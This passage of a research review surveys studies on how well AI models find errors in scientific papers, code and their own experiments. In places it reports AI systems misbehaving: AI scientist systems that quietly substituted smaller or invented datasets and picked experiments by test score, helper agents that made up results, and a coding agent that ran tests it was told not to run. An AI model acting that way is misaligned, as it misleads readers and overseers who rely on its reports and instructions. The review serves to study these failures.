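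Jayaram and colleagues list these scores next to SPOT's original best of 21.1%, which makes progress look faster than it was. The 21.1% includes the duplicated figures, on which o3 scored zero. On the 48 errors that a reader could detect from text alone, mostly in equations and proofs, o3's recall was already 34.6%. The newer test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, although a person audited each grade.

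The withdrawal notices are also public, so a newer model may have seen them in training, and PAT's final agent could have found them on the web. Zhang and Abernethy denied their models web access for this reason. The improvement from 55.2% to 89.7% is probably real at least in part, since both systems used the same underlying model and grader. But Jayaram and colleagues report only recall, so their test doesn't show how many false alarms an author would have to read to find those 26 errors.

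#### How much the grader matters

Zhang and Abernethy's results show how much a score can depend on the grader. They tested models on 245 withdrawn papers and let each model report up to five problems per paper. A paper counted as a hit if at least one reported problem matched the authors' withdrawal notice. Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the matches.

o3 had a hit rate of 50.2% when it judged its own reports and 80.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them. Requiring both judges to agree gave 48.2%. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation and the notice mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini accepted the match because it thought the two were "extremely likely" to be the same equation.

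Even the stricter 48.2% is more than twice o3's recall on SPOT. SPOT also required models to locate the error correctly and included duplicated figures, which probably explains much of the gap. Given this gap, quoting any single number as a model's recall on real errors would be misleading.

### *To Err Is Human*: checking published machine learning papers

Researchers can also run a checker on papers with no answer key and have people judge whether its reports are correct. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) did this for 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading machine learning venues: 1,600 from the ICLR conference (2018–2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021–2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022–2025).

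Their checker calls GPT-5 twice. The first call lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. The second re-examines the list, removes likely false alarms and marks the mistakes that might be substantive. The instructions exclude matters of judgement, including the choice of experimental design, so weak baselines and missing ablations do not count as mistakes.

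The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Of these mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the increase, but the average also rose when the checker was run on only the first ten pages.

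#### How many of the reports were correct

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. This is good evidence that most of the reported mistakes were real, but the reviewers had built the checker themselves. They also drew the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive mistake, so precision could differ on other papers.

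False alarms often came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, turning a correct rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ into $1/n$, and the checker reported this as an error in the paper. Son and colleagues had the same problem in an early run on a mathematics paper.

Recall required planted errors after all. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% on average over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). If precision and recall were the same across the whole sample, the average paper would contain about

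$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5$$

objective mistakes. The true number is higher if natural mistakes are harder to find than planted ones.

#### Minor slips and broken theorems

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The reviewers classed 86 of the 263 (33%) as substantive, and the share is probably lower for papers in general, because of how they chose the 60 papers. Their broad definition of substantive covers mistakes that could change some of a paper's results or their interpretation, and also mistakes that could confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. One substantive mistake was a dataset size given as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. A typical minor one was in a robotics paper, which gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

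A few mistakes did undermine their paper's main results. In a 2020 paper on control, one invalid step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

Judging severity can be harder than finding the mistake. A paper from 2023 claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, meaning that $x^\top M x$ is never negative for any vector $x$. A small example refutes this:

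$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $A$ and $B$ have the property, but for $x = (1, -2)$ the product gives $-1$. The checker labeled this mistake minor, but the human reviewer considered it substantive. Overall, the checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of those. It missed 24 that they considered substantive.

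The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes. The reviewers accepted 157 of these fixes, so it correctly repaired about 65% of the 240 mistakes.

### Why precision can be 6% in one study and 83% in the other

SPOT and *To Err Is Human* seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. SPOT counts the one or two errors per paper that somebody noticed and the authors admitted, while Bianchi and colleagues count any objective mistake that a reviewer can confirm. The same list of reports could get both scores. Suppose a checker reads 100 papers, reports mistakes as often as theirs did and is right equally often, but finds only as many of the admitted errors as o3 did on SPOT:

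| | Number in 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Reports | 466 |
| Reports that a reviewer would confirm | 388 |
| Errors in a SPOT-style key | 110 |
| Errors in the key that the checker finds | 23 |

Precision would be 83% (388/466) if a reviewer checked every report, but 5% (23/466) if the reports were scored against the key, because that scoring counts every confirmed mistake outside the key as a false alarm.

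In the few papers that experts checked, though, o3's low precision on SPOT came mostly from its own mistakes rather than from gaps in the answer key. Son and colleagues had the experts examine unmatched reports on these papers, and they found only one genuine error that was missing from the key, a surface area in the wrong unit. Many of the other reports were misreadings. For example, o3 claimed that a chemistry paper contradicted itself by recommending an acid concentration of at most 0.016 and then using 0.2, but the 0.016 limit was for the final mixture and 0.2 was the concentration of the acid before mixing.

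The newer checker used a stronger model and a filter for false alarms, and it was tested on papers from a single field. Any of these differences could have raised its precision. Bianchi and colleagues did not run their checker on SPOT, so its recall on admitted errors is unknown.

Experts in other fields have also confirmed some of the errors that AI reviewers found. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One confirmed that an AI reviewer had caught numbers printed in the wrong order, which gave a physiologically impossible value.

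#### Flagged papers are a poor measure of bad papers

Large-scale checks give very different estimates of how many papers contain errors. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated check of over 65,000 mathematics papers, with error rates from 3.6% to 13.6% depending on the field. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged 99.2% of the machine learning papers it examined. A gap this large must come mostly from what each system counts as an error, though machine learning papers may also be written less carefully than mathematics papers.

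Whether a paper is flagged can also depend more on the model than on the paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked open models whether articles in eight journals had "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. In a spot check, some of the claimed errors were not errors, some were real but minor, and some were plausible. An editor can't use such verdicts to decide which papers need attention, because the models flag nearly all of them. A useful screening tool has to distinguish minor errors, such as a missing decimal point, from serious ones, such as a broken proof, and the disagreements over severity suggest that this is still difficult.

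### Authors who check their papers before submission

Authors are well placed to judge a report on their own paper because they know what they did and usually have the data and code. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, tried this in November 2025, and ICML did in January 2026. Both offered authors one PAT review before the submission deadline. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions using a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test. Only the authors saw the reviews.

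| Survey answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| PAT found a significant error in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| The authors ran new experiments because of the review | not reported | 31% |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |

One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" and had to change or add seven or eight pages to fix it.

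The percentages work out to about 270 reports of significant errors. Authors have little reason to invent mistakes in their own work, so this is decent evidence that PAT found many real ones. But only about 18% of submissions have a survey response, assuming one response per submission, and authors who got a useful review may have been more likely to answer. If PAT found nothing significant for anyone who did not respond, the rate across all submissions would be about 6%. Nobody independently confirmed the errors, and authors may have disagreed about what counts as significant. Authors also complained that PAT sometimes rejected correct proofs, and more than a third of the ICML respondents did not describe its feedback as mostly factual.

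Trials like these can reveal errors that would never appear in a retraction or erratum, because the authors fix them before anyone else reads the paper. A conference could get much better data by asking authors to mark each report as correct, wrong or trivial. It could then measure precision for every type of error, including experimental flaws, which SPOT barely covers and Bianchi and colleagues left out.

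## How much does it help to have the code and logs, and to run things?

Having the code and logs helps a great deal, because many errors aren't visible in the finished paper. How much a model gains from also running the code is less clear. The gain is small for bugs in ordinary software, and hardly anyone has measured it for machine learning experiments.

### Four levels of evidence

A checker may have only the paper, or also the code, the logs of past runs, and a computer on which to run things. Each addition exposes errors that were invisible before, as in these examples from the X-ray experiment:

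| What the checker gets | An error that first becomes visible |
|---|---|
| The paper | The claim rests on a difference of eight images |
| The code | The new layer is missing from the list of parameters to update |
| The run logs | The team tried forty versions and reported the one with the best test score |
| The ability to run things | The split by patient does not separate patients |

In the last example, the code splits the images by a column called `patient_id`, but whoever prepared the file gave every image its own number in that column. Someone who only reads the code has no reason to suspect this. A one-line program that counts the distinct values would find 10,000, although the paper reports 4,000 patients.

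A higher level doesn't make the lower ones unnecessary. Rerunning the final program, for example, would not reveal the other 39 versions.

### Comparing a paper with its code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models notice when a paper and its code disagree. It collected 92 real mismatches from complaints users posted on GitHub and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper. In one case, the paper describes a network that scales and shifts its internal signals by two computed amounts. The code first squeezes both amounts into the range 0 to 1, so anyone who rebuilt the network from the paper would get a different one.

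There are three types of mismatch. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a code omission, the code leaves out a step that the paper describes. In a paper omission, the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions. The benchmark excludes plain bugs, so it does not measure whether a model would find the untrained layer.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code, to read but not to run. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches between paper and code (46.7%). The benchmark also has 543 mismatches that GPT-5 planted, and GPT-5 itself found 70.0% of those. Across all the models, scores on planted and real mismatches correlated at 0.94, so planted mismatches seem to work well for ranking models, even if scores on them are too high.

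Paper omissions, where the code includes an important detail that the paper leaves out, were the hardest type. For the other two types, a model can check that everything the paper describes is in the code. To find an omission, it has to decide which details in the code matter, and code is full of details that no paper needs to mention. Recall also fell as the combined length of paper and code grew, so extra evidence can lower recall even when it is relevant.

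When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and kept the code, the best models' recall on real mismatches fell by about half on average. It's odd that recall didn't fall further. Some repositories summarise the paper in a readme file, which may have helped, but the models may also have remembered published papers from training. Most of the best models did worst on papers from 2025, which fits the idea that they remembered older ones.

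When the models reported a mismatch between paper and code that wasn't in the answer key, they were usually right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 such reports on 20 papers. They judged 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports to be correct, 86% of GPT-5's, and 67% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. But every paper in the benchmark has at least one known mismatch, so the test can't measure how often a model would report a mismatch when the code matches the paper.

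#### Checking in both directions

*Dude*, from September 2026, describes a system designed partly to find omissions in papers. Some of its agents list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code. Others list the notable steps in the code and look for each one in the paper.

A simple version of this two-way check found more mismatches but raised many more false alarms. Some arose because an agent read a specific detail into a general statement in the paper, then reported that the code lacked it. Others arose because agents that started from the code reported trivial details. The full system therefore has the paper-side agents correct such misreadings in up to two rounds of exchange, and it filters out code details that have little to do with the paper's contribution.

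These counts follow from the percentages reported for GPT-5.4 on the 92 real mismatches:

| System | Mismatches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One model reading the paper and code | 54 | 5 |
| Simple two-way check | 69 | 24 |
| Dude without the filters | 75 | 26 |
| Dude without the exchange | 69 | 10 |
| Dude | 74 | 5 |

Dude found 20 more mismatches than the single model, with the same number of false alarms and only 7% more tokens. This is a large improvement for a change in procedure alone. The false alarm count is somewhat uncertain because it leaves out correct reports that were missing from the answer key, and because a language model helped decide which reports were wrong. The result was similar in a separate trial on 20 recent conference papers, where Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single model.

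The single model already found 54, well above the 43 that the best models found in the original test. Part of that gap is probably due to the model being newer, but the two tests also used different judges.

Scientists who assessed AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also saw value in reading code. One confirmed from the code that a reviewer's claim of data leakage was right. Another said the AI reviewer had found a problem in the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. If real, the problem would make the paper's core data wrong. These are individual comments, and not all of the experts checked for themselves that the criticism they praised was correct; one had asked another language model.

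### What logs add when an AI system does the research

Logs matter most for choices that a researcher makes between runs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied such choices by testing two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls. These systems carry out a whole project, from the idea to the paper. The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

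The first was a biased choice of benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets and was given only their names and the best earlier scores. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets. When the prompt included the earlier scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left them out.

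To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that applies the correct rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that the system accessed the test labels. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory did so. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used a smaller sample of the data or made up its own dataset, and four of those runs reported accuracies of 97% or more. Agent Laboratory did the same in 2 of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

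To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy to report and arranged the test labels so that one would look better. They found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the flattering one, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs when the prompt listed that measure first, and usually reported both when the prompt listed the other first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted its own.

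The last pitfall, post-hoc selection, was the most serious. Both systems have a step that chooses among finished experiments with access to their test scores, and readers of the final paper see only the chosen experiment. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same one was best in training, validation and testing. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

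Both systems ran on older models, so these rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The point about where the evidence is found is less likely to become outdated.

#### The same projects with and without code and logs

Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect the pitfalls. For each pitfall, they prepared 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

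| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False positive rate, paper alone | False positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

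Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. For leakage, the paper may have contained no evidence of the flaw. The two systems had not leaked test data themselves, so Luo and colleagues altered the code to put test data into the training set and changed the logs to match, but they do not describe changing the papers. The rise from 45.5% to 80.0% may therefore reflect access to the evidence more than how well the model used it.

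The result may still be realistic, since real leaks often leave the paper unchanged too. But the study had no condition that provided the paper and code without the logs, so we can't separate the effect of the code from that of the logs. The code probably matters more for detecting leakage, and the logs for detecting post-hoc selection.

Adding the logs and code to the papers raised the model's overall recall from 47.0% to 78.3%. If 200 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the model would catch 94 of them from the papers alone and wrongly flag 354 sound ones. With the logs and code, it would catch 157 and wrongly flag 240, so someone would still have to investigate about three false alarms for every two real problems.

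### Automatic provenance checks

A program can do part of this work by tracing each reported number to its source. In the system that Dong tested, the report must give the source file and the exact passage for each number. The program looks up the passage and compares the numbers, without needing a model's judgment. The check fails if, for example, the number is 91.0% in the report and 90.1% in the log.

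The check described earlier caught every report that disagreed with its sources, but it missed every error that was consistent across the log, the results file and the report. A model reader flagged most of those consistent errors. Dong also reran the program and compared its output with the report, which caught 70 of the 74 errors of both kinds.

The four misses came from the comparison's tolerance for rounding. The usual setting treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about $10^{-8}$, so a result of $10^{-12}$ reported as $10^{-9}$ passes, even though it is a thousand times too large.

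Rerunning looks like the best of the three methods here, partly because every program in the study had passed its tests and only the reported numbers were wrong. If the program has a bug, a rerun produces the same wrong number. The X-ray network with the untrained layer would score 91.0% again, and neither the provenance check nor the rerun would catch the bug.

Dong also compared programs and models on data, using 120-row tables from physical science. Half of the tables had a planted fault. A program with rules based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and none of the 140 sound ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65 faulty tables and 4 sound ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables, because they tended to catch different faults. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program finds instantly. It also missed all 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled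 some of the target values, a fault that may only show up if someone analyses how the columns relate. But it found a value in the wrong unit that the program's rules had missed, on the grounds that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6.

Extra material can also mislead a model. In Dong's earlier test on scientific code, instructions that named a single step instead of opening with the whole problem lowered both recall and the false positive rate. But the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 19 to 37 points, so the model had become better at telling good programs from bad ones rather than just flagging fewer programs. The new instructions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change helped.

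This is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Most of the right answers came from tests and planted errors, but language models alone judged whether individual objections were sound.

### Debugging as a loop of guesses and measurements

A reviewer can answer many questions about a program just by reading its code. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a DeepSeek model worked through short Python programs without running them. None of its 337 statements about the programs' structure was wrong. Its only mistakes were in about 1% of its 920 statements about values in a particular run, such as the number of times a loop repeats. But training a network involves millions of values that nobody can work out by reading the code.

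Investigative debugging obtains those values in a loop. The checker forms a hypothesis about the cause, then takes a measurement whose result depends on whether the hypothesis is true. The result either rules out the hypothesis or justifies trying a fix.

Suppose a checker suspects that the new layer in the X-ray network never trained. It saves a copy of the layer's parameters, runs ten updates, and compares the parameters with the copy. If nothing has changed, either the layer is missing from the list of parameters to update or its gradients are zero. The checker then prints the gradients. If they are not zero, the layer is missing from the list, so the checker adds it and confirms that its parameters now change.

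All of this takes a few minutes. Finding out whether the repair improves accuracy takes far longer. In the earlier example, with a true gain of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of one point between runs, an 80% chance of detecting the gain required about 26 runs of each version. If each run takes four hours on one GPU, that is 208 GPU-hours.

An agent may be tempted to retrain once and see whether the score goes up. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain line is a bug whose repair would add 0.8 points, and that otherwise the edit does nothing. One new run would beat one old run 71% of the time after a real repair, and 50% of the time after a harmless edit. If the score rises, the probability that the line was a bug becomes

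$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.71}{0.2 \times 0.71 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.26.$$

Four hours of computing have raised the agent's confidence from 20% to 26%. Comparing the layer's parameters before and after ten updates would have nearly settled the question. An agent that tries ten harmless edits, with one run each, is even worse off, because the best of the ten runs will on average score 1.5 points above the mean by luck.

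#### When a completed run is poor evidence

A run can also finish without testing the claim. The reviewing system in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) runs a paper's code, but counts a result as evidence only if the dataset, metric and trained model all match those in the claim. If the code fails to start, an agent has up to three rounds to fix file paths or install missing software, but it may not change the model, the data or the evaluation. Without such rules, an agent that can't find the full test set might run the code on a small sample and report that the result holds, much as the AI scientist systems substituted data of their own.

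In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked what agents had reported for 409 reproduction tasks from eight machine learning papers. They found 33 invalid outcomes (8%) with the papers' original code, and 6 with versions of the code that had clearer support for reproduction. An 8% error rate is more serious here than it would be for many other purposes, because the errors are in the check itself and a reader would tend to trust a result that an agent says it has reproduced.

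### The same bugs with and without execution

The cleanest way to measure the value of running code is to give one model the same errors twice, once with execution and once without. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, did this with 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, the benchmark of ordinary software. The table gives the share of bugs that each agent fixed, over both halves of the set:

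| Agent | Without execution | With unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Execution raised the two commercial agents' scores by an average of 1.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Without it, Claude Code used about 56 to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Lin and colleagues at first only told the agents not to run tests, and Claude Code sometimes ran them anyway, but blocking the commands gave a similar result.

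Execution helped so little partly because the agents rarely needed it to find the bug. The commercial agents edited the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything. The agents' own tests were also usually too weak to expose their mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the tests the agents chose to run. An agent that misunderstands a bug will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the wrong repair passes and looks correct.

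The open model did best when its instructions allowed only one test run, fixing 15.5% of the bugs. With unlimited runs, test output took up much of the limited text it could read at once, and the model more often failed to produce a repair.

I doubt that these results carry over to machine learning experiments. Each SWE-bench task describes what goes wrong, which often points to the faulty code, whereas a flawed experiment usually produces a plausible score and comes with no description of a problem. Measurements should therefore help more with flawed experiments, as they did for Ekka, which found faulty components by comparing two programs' outputs. But machine learning tests are slower and noisier, and the agents in BuggyMLE often restored the score while leaving bugs in place.

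No published study seems to have given one model the same planted machine learning errors with and without execution. The closest comparison, by Yue and colleagues, tested the FactReview system on 28 papers with code. Without execution, the system wrongly accepted 8.0% of flawed or doubtful claims, up from 6.5%, and confirmed 76.8% of sound claims, down from 80.0%. Both changes favour running the code, but they are small for a sample of 28 papers. The system also had only an hour per paper, too little to retrain most networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a longer investigation could find.

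On the full set of 300 papers, FactReview wrongly accepted 6.8% of the flawed or doubtful claims, compared with 15.3% for Codex. Codex used the same underlying model and could also run code within the same one-hour limit, so the ability to run code can't explain FactReview's lead. FactReview's procedure for deciding what to check and what counts as evidence probably mattered more.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would come closer to answering this directly. It would use accepted papers with public code, add versions with planted defects such as missing seeds or a baseline with a different budget, and compare reviewers who see only the manuscript with reviewers who get a package built from the code. Isolating the value of running the code would also require a group of reviewers who can read it but not run it.

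## Do models catch errors in their own experiments?

Models often miss errors in their own work when nobody asks them to check. Asking them to review the finished work helps, but they can break things that worked before. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software and mathematics problems, plus two case studies of machine learning research.

Nearly all the tests in earlier sections gave a model someone else's work with instructions to find a fault. An agent that runs its own experiment may have to notice a problem while working on something else. If someone later asks it to review the result, the request at least prompts it to look for problems. A high score for checking other people's papers doesn't show how well a model does in either situation.

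### Why an agent may overlook its own mistake

Suppose an agent runs the X-ray experiment and believes that every image shows a different patient. It splits the images at random, then checks that no image appears in two sets, and the check passes. The false belief caused the leak and also led the agent to write a check that could not detect it. Something similar probably happened in Lin and colleagues' study of ordinary software, where most of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own tests.

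The leak also raises the score, so the agent has no reason to suspect a bug. Suppose it runs 100 experiments, of which 20 have a bug that raises the score and 20 have a bug that lowers it. If it looks for bugs only after a disappointing score, and finds 80% of the bugs that lower the score, it fixes 16. Of the 24 that remain, 20 make the method look better than it is.

Asking the agent to review its work removes one of these obstacles, because the agent then looks for errors even when the score is good. Another reviewer can remove the other obstacle, but only if it doesn't share the agent's false belief. Noticing a problem unprompted is therefore probably the hardest of the three situations.

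### Defects that nobody mentioned

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice defects in ordinary software without being prompted to look for them. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, has 212 tasks from 35 open-source projects. Each task comes from two real changes to a project. The first achieved its purpose but introduced a defect, and the second fixed that defect, typically about three months later. The agent receives a description of the first change and writes its own version. Hidden tests then check whether it completed the task and whether it avoided the defect. The agent has to do both, because it could avoid the defect by changing nothing.

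In one task, models have to change the order of the steps a Python library follows to build a class. Users can supply a function that processes the class's fields, and that function often returns a generator, an object whose values can be read only once. In the new order, the library reads the generator twice and gets nothing the second time. Storing the values in a tuple fixes this in one line, but all eleven models missed it.

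On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, at 24.5%. The average for doing both was 18.5% for defects that raise an error and 12.5% for silent ones.

When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models, the models repaired it 91.2% of the time. The same models completed about 20% of the original tasks without the defect, but comparing these two figures somewhat exaggerates the gap, because in the repair test the original task was already done and the agent only had to write the repair. A fairer comparison counts only the tasks that the models completed themselves, which was about 75% of them, and they avoided the defect in roughly 27% of those. The gap between 27% and 91% is still very large, and it suggests that the main difficulty is noticing the defect.

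Foresight-SWE can't show whether agents are worse than people at avoiding defects, because it includes only cases where the original developers failed to avoid them. An agent can also avoid a defect just because it happens to choose a different design.

#### Asking the agent to look

Patel and colleagues tried two ways of prompting three of the models to look for defects. In one, they instructed the model to work out edge cases that the description did not mention, and to do this before, during and after writing the code. In the other, they used the coding tool's built-in review command, then let the same agent fix whatever the review found. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed while avoiding the defect and, in brackets, the percentage it completed with or without the defect.

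| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 18.4 (84.4) | 24.5 (77.8) | 17.0 (59.9) |
| Edge-case instruction | 31.6 (82.5) | 32.5 (75.5) | 13.7 (44.8) |
| Self-review | 24.1 (69.8) | 35.8 (68.4) | 18.4 (57.1) |
| Both | 32.5 (70.3) | 35.8 (64.6) | 14.2 (42.5) |

The edge-case instruction helped the two stronger models with little downside, but it made Sonnet 5 worse. Self-review increased the share of defect-free solutions for all three models, though only slightly for Sonnet 5, but it also lowered their completion rates.

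With self-review, Opus 5 left the defect in fewer completed tasks (69, down from 113) but failed more tasks (67, up from 47). In one task, when given the edge-case instruction, Opus 5 anticipated the later repair, but it also tidied up other code and broke what the task had asked for.

False alarms in this setting cause such breakages, as well as unnecessary defensive code. The benchmark does not penalise the unnecessary code, so its scores may overstate the benefit of prompting to a programmer who has to maintain the result.

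### Two research projects

An agent doing research has no hidden tests to satisfy, and its mistake may be in the design of the experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows how agents handle this in two projects. For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and rented GPUs. One project was to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its parameter space. The other was to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rated the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

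The agents caught some serious errors. In the tabular project, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. In the personality project, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF rejected the first draft. The working agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for, and the paper's headline claim no longer held once a rival method got the same training budget. Helper agents made up or misreported results in five known cases. The main agents, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, whereas the AI scientist systems in the previous section sometimes failed to disclose that they had replaced the data.

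Other errors survived into the final papers:

- The tabular agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The expert reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without the trait.
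- The main text of the tabular paper described one detection method and its appendix described another, even after ten rounds of review and revision.

The agents' own reviews had pointed out the first two problems. One objected that six failed statistics do not establish the absence of an advantage. But the reviews listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the working agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Here the agents failed less at noticing the errors than at fixing them. The expert who reviewed the tabular paper praised its honesty about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible rating.

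The agents also gave up on ideas after small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment gives a positive result 30% of the time if the idea works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a negative result, the probability that the idea works is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.42.$$

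The experiment has hardly changed the odds. Even so, the tabular agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but did not return to any of them or try a new one.

Two projects can't establish how often this happens. A system that succeeded on 70% of such questions would still fail on both 9% of the time. The reviewers had also answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. A second attempt at the tabular project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same failings. This makes it less likely that one model or setup caused them, but the attempt tested the same research question.

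### The same error as one's own or someone else's

Early research proposed self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its own answers, as a remedy for inaccuracy. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted language model. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training in self-correction.

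A model that fails to correct its own error may not know the right answer, or may know it and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The tests also include longer mathematical solutions with errors in the reasoning. Tsui defines the blind spot as

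$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but only 28% of the time when the error seems to be its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Models trained to reason this way had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own replies. Training data seem to explain much of the difference, because the training examples for ordinary chat models rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Training one model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the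 error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open models and found that the models often corrected them, including models without special training in long reasoning. The position of the error may explain part of the disagreement with Tsui. In Tsui's simplest test, the model has already stated its final answer, whereas a model has more chance to correct an error in the middle of its reasoning.

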